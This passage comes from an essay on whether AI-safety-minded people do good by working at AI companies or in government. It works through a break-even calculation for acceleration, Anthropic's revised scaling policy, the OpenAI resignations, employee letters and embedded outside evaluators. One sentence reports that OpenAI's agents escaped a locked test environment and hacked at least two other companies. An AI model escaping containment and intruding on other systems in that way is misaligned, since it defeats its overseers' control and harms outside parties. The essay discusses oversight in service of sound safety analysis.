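Karnofsky also rejects the idea that working at an AI company is like littering, where each person should do what would be best if everyone like them did it. That reasoning would apply if all the companies wanted to slow down but feared falling behind, but he thinks too many of them simply want to win and would welcome Anthropic's departure. Wiblin suggested that this may have been less true around 2019 to 2021, when the leaders of the main companies were more anxious about AGI. Karnofsky agreed up to a point, but doubted that people would have used the extra time well.

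Wiblin also asked whether some leaders might be more worried than they admit. Karnofsky said he was reasonably well placed to know what major figures say in different settings, and that he would have "egg on my face" if most of them secretly wanted to slow down. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim. It also describes attitudes in mid-2025, and his estimate of a slight effect would need to change if enough leaders became willing to slow down together.

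### The break-even loss

A third commenter on Rogero's post doubted that the companies' chance was anywhere near 20%, but accepted the figure for the sake of argument and asked how much the extra 0.01 would reduce the chance of success elsewhere. The commenter supposed that nonprofit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving the problem if they had enough time, and argued that a person who joins a company does net harm if they speed it up enough to lower the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 or more.

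The commenter did not explain the figure, but it is correct in percentage points if the two efforts are independent and either success is enough. The companies have a 20% chance of success and the nonprofits have an 80% chance, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.8 × 0.2), or 84%. Raising the companies' chance by 0.01 points helps only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it adds 0.002 points to the total. Lowering the nonprofits' chance hurts only in the 80% of cases where the companies fail, so a drop of 0.002 ÷ 0.8, or 0.0025 points, cancels the gain. That drop takes the nonprofits from 80% to 79.9975%.

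In relative terms, the companies' chance rises by 0.05% and the nonprofits' chance falls by about 0.003%. Someone who compared these percentages would wrongly conclude that the job does far more good than harm.

In general, the break-even loss is the gain times (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*). The table keeps the gain at 0.01 points and varies the invented starting chances.

| Companies' chance | Nonprofits' chance | Break-even loss, in percentage points | Loss relative to the nonprofits' chance |
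|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.0025 | 0.003% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.0021 | 0.003% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.011 | 0.11% |

It would make little difference here if the companies' chance were lower than 20%, unless that also meant one person could add less. The nonprofits' chance matters much more. People who expect outside research to fail can tolerate over four times as much acceleration as those who expect it to succeed, who should worry about even a very small amount.

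If each extra month would add one percentage point to the nonprofits' chance, a loss of 0.0025 points is equivalent to just under two hours of acceleration, and a loss of 0.011 points to about eight hours. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the field. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, that person would bring advanced AI forward by about an hour and a half for every year they worked. A safety researcher who sped up progress a tenth as much would bring it forward by about nine minutes a year.

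On these numbers, a safety researcher who actually adds 0.01 points could do more good than harm over a ten-year career. Someone who mainly makes models more capable would use up the two hours in about fifteen months. But a researcher at a frontier company probably contributes more to progress than the average conference author. The calculation also assumes that companies would use the nonprofits' solution without help from anyone inside. If they would need that help, some insiders are worth more than the calculation implies.

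### Harm from government work

Government jobs mostly avoid the acceleration problem but can do damage in other ways. 80,000 Hours rates the risk of accidental harm higher in the US government than on most other governance paths. Small policies can have large effects, and most colleagues will not prioritise AI safety. Mistakes also last longer, because reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report or changing a company's practice.

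A staffer can tie AI safety to one political camp, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss. This is hard to avoid in Congress, where nearly all jobs are partisan. Officials can also give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is, or that the risks are lower than they are. Thomson's pamphlet is an example of how a doubter can end up doing this kind of work. The corporate equivalent is safetywashing, in which companies use safety research for publicity although it does little to make their models safer. Policymakers could also suppress very beneficial technology, and this harm may be the hardest to notice because nobody sees the lost benefits.

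80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that might have a big negative effect, to get training and learn from the field's experience, and to take on projects that match their abilities. The last point is a reason for newcomers to start in junior posts, where a supervisor is more likely to see their mistakes before they make it into law. But that oversight also limits the good they can do.

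## What happened to people who took such jobs

A few people have taken these jobs publicly enough that outsiders can see what happened next. Their careers are evidence about whether insiders change decisions, whether they must be senior to do so, and whether they keep their own judgement.

### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its responsible scaling policy. His formal role was to advise the officer who oversees the policy, but he probably had more influence than most advisers because he had run one of AI safety's main funders and is married to the company's president.

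At the time, Anthropic had committed to pause if its models reached a new level of capability before it had the safeguards the policy required. In February 2026 it released a third version of the policy, and Karnofsky led the work on it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and turned some of the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting models from theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals.

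Karnofsky said he had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He thought the strictest requirements could not be met in the time available. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a pause, so staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

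This is a clear case of an insider changing an important decision. Some of the change would probably have happened without him, because the old policy already had an escape clause for when competitors were less careful, and Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. He may have had more influence on the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

It is harder to tell whether Karnofsky kept his judgement. He now thinks that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had assumed in 2023. He may have learned this from experience, but the conclusion also suits his employer, Anthropic. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the revision abandons many commitments, and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made them. Williams and Freund, who don't work there, reacted rather negatively at first but became more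 positive after a closer look, deciding that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. So outsiders can reach Karnofsky's position too, although Williams and Freund still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Karnofsky may have had more influence on these policies before he took the job, when he worked on the idea with METR. After Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks. According to Williams and Freund, laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks.

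### The OpenAI departures

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

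Sutskever and Leike were among OpenAI's most senior employees. Sutskever also sat on the board, and in November 2023 he voted with other members to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. High rank at OpenAI was not enough to win a conflict with a chief executive whom most of the staff supported. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued similar research there, so the field did not lose his work.

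Daniel Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI, much less senior than Sutskever and Leike. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

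Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Within about a week, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity and would release former employees from the restriction. Without the publicity, OpenAI might have kept the agreements for years, since earlier leavers had signed them and kept quiet. So a relatively junior person helped change a company policy, but did so by leaving and with a journalist's help.

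Kokotajlo also signed a June 2024 open letter warning that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns (The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). A year after he left OpenAI, he and colleagues at his nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published his best-known work, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it.

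Kokotajlo had written a widely read forecast in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so he might have found an audience anyway. But his time at the company and what he was willing to give up on leaving probably made people take him more seriously. Rogero doubts that one more whistleblower with little access would add anything, but Kokotajlo's example suggests that someone can be useful without a secret document if they are willing to give up enough to show they mean what they say.

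Agreements like OpenAI's change what people say, even if their views stay the same. Joe Carlsmith tried to deal with this before he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He and the company agreed that he would need its approval for what he wrote about his work there, but could write freely on other topics if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave, and said that being unable to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave.

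Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith published some of his disagreements, so outsiders can compare his later views with them. He was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thought the typical Anthropic employee was, and thought he might have pushed harder for regulation than the company did. He declined to promise that his views would not move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something. He wrote this before starting the job, so it does not show whether he kept his independence. He also had about seven years of research at Open Philanthropy and a public readership, and a new graduate would have much less power to negotiate.

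### Employees acting together

A thousand employees might have a lot of influence even if one has little. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

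Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of them. OpenAI also issued a statement of support, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It is therefore hard to read the letter as staff forcing their leaders to act. The leaders also had their own reason to act, because OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The letter may have mattered more to governments, by showing them how many people inside the companies shared the concern.

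By November, staff seemed to disagree more with their leaders. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first or no longer understood how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

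These people were clearly still worried, which is evidence against the strongest form of the capture argument. But Mills does not name them, and Thomson's colleagues in the 1960s also had private doubts and kept working. And people who talk to a reporter about their fears are probably more worried than the average employee.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first main stage of training) by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no security incident prompted the decision. Nobody has publicly credited staff pressure for the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its reply to Mills, so her article did not cause it. Employees may have argued for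 it privately, or Amodei may have decided without them.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the decision would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The earlier rough figure was an hour and a half of acceleration per researcher per year. At that rate, even two to three days would cancel out about 32 to 48 years of one researcher's work, so anyone who really did influence such a decision would have done more than most people could in a career.

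People may have some influence on a company without working there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If this is right, an applicant with several offers can have some effect, however junior or senior. But Amodei has an obvious interest in the story and names no company that changed its policy as a result.

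### Government posts

| Person and post | Rank | Decision or work | What might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, April to August 2025 | Senior adviser | Lead writer of the US AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 | President Trump had ordered a plan in January, so someone would have written one |
| Jade Leung, UK AI Security Institute, from late 2023 | Chief technology officer, and later the prime minister's AI adviser | Built up the government's ability to test frontier models | The government had begun recruiting a team for this before she arrived |
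| Ben Buchanan, White House, until January 2025 | President Biden's special adviser on AI | Helped shape the 2023 executive order on AI | Many other officials worked on the order |
| Chris Soghoian, office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2017 | TechCongress fellow | Advised on cybersecurity while Wyden pressed for better protection of government email | Security groups were asking for the same thing |

Ball, as a lead writer of the Action Plan, probably had the most direct effect on a text. The plan mainly aimed to speed up American AI, but it also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government testing, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Another lead writer might have left some of this out. Ball had been a think tank researcher who wrote a newsletter about AI policy, and he spent about four months in the job. He was there at the right time, as the argument about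 policy windows recommends, but he had not waited years in a junior post.

Leung also started in research, working on AI governance at Oxford and then at OpenAI before she joined the British government. Her positions suggest a lot of influence, but it is hard to tell from public information which decisions would have gone differently without her. The same is true of most officials, who are supposed to advise in private.

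Buchanan's case shows how quickly political influence can end. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office, and Buchanan left with the rest of the administration. But the US AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* later reported that it was about to get another new director. Someone who builds an institution may therefore have an effect that outlasts their own access, if the next government has a use for the institution.

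Of the four, Soghoian comes closest to being a junior hire. In July 2017 Wyden asked the Department of Homeland Security to require federal agencies to adopt a standard that makes it harder to send fake emails in their name. The department did so in October. Only Wyden signed the letter, so Soghoian's part in it can only be inferred from his job. But he already had a doctorate and had been the principal technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union. His reputation as an expert seems more likely than his title of fellow to explain why a senator listened to him.

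Fellowships are the usual way for people with technical knowledge to get jobs in Congress without working their way up. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute, which paid for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies that worked on AI. Critics said that this let a billionaire's foundation influence policy, and that a focus on catastrophic risk suited leading AI companies and drew attention away from present harms. Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic, including through Karnofsky's marriage, made the arrangement look worse.

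Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected the criticism. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and does not direct fellows' work once they are placed. Even without directing fellows, a funder can influence policy by choosing which kinds of experts an understaffed office can have for free. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for more experts. Meanwhile, some colleagues will probably ask fellows who pays their salaries.

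### Access without a job

Some outsiders now have much of the access an employee has. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, which would free them from one of the pressures on ordinary employees.

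*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the removed evidence.

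On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic's August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research was low, but disagreed about the company's own early warning threshold, which it thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed. METR could say this publicly, whereas an employee would normally have to raise it internally. However, readers cannot check much of METR's evidence.

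In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Critics doubt that embedded evaluators can hold a company to account. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Evaluators can therefore face some of the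 same social pressure as employees, even if they own no shares in the company.

Gyges wrote before METR's November reports, and METR's willingness to disagree in public is some evidence against the harshest version of the criticism. It is less clear that the evaluators can change what Anthropic does. They have no vote on whether to train or release a model, and rely on the company, the public or a regulator to act on their findings. Very few of these jobs exist, so they are not yet much of an alternative for people starting out.

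### The missing careers

Most of these people are in the public record because something notable happened to them, so their stories don't show how often people in such jobs succeed. Suppose journalists had found ten junior staffers who each changed an important policy. The success rate would be an encouraging one in ten if 100 people had taken such jobs, but only one in 500 if 5,000 had.

Public accounts of these jobs can omit both failures and successes. People who achieve nothing rarely write about it, and a congressional aide who fixes a bad clause may never mention it because the member gets the credit. Non-disparagement agreements like the ones OpenAI used also silenced some of the people with the worst experiences. Carlsmith lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies about Anthropic too, so the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

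Most of the known cases also involve people who were already senior or well known when they started. Karnofsky, Carlsmith, Ball and Leung had all done research or writing about AI first, much of it far from any decision. Their careers fit the claim that being close to a decision matters, but give little support for taking a junior post to get there. They suggest that research can also lead to such jobs.

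Nobody has published the share of people in entry-level posts who go on to affect an important decision about AI. Fellowship programmes can count how many fellows they place and how many stay in government, but those counts don't measure the fellows' effect on decisions. The research on legislative staff contains little about newcomers and nothing about AI companies, so it doesn't provide the figure either.

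Fellowship programmes are well placed to find out what happened to people who took these jobs. They could follow everyone who reached the final round in a given year and compare the people they accepted with those they narrowly rejected, who would have had similar ability and ambition. After three years, they could ask both groups which decisions they had worked on, and ask each person's supervisor what would have been different without that person. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong intern can reach an influential policy role in two to three years, so enough time has already passed to test that estimate on people who started in 2023.
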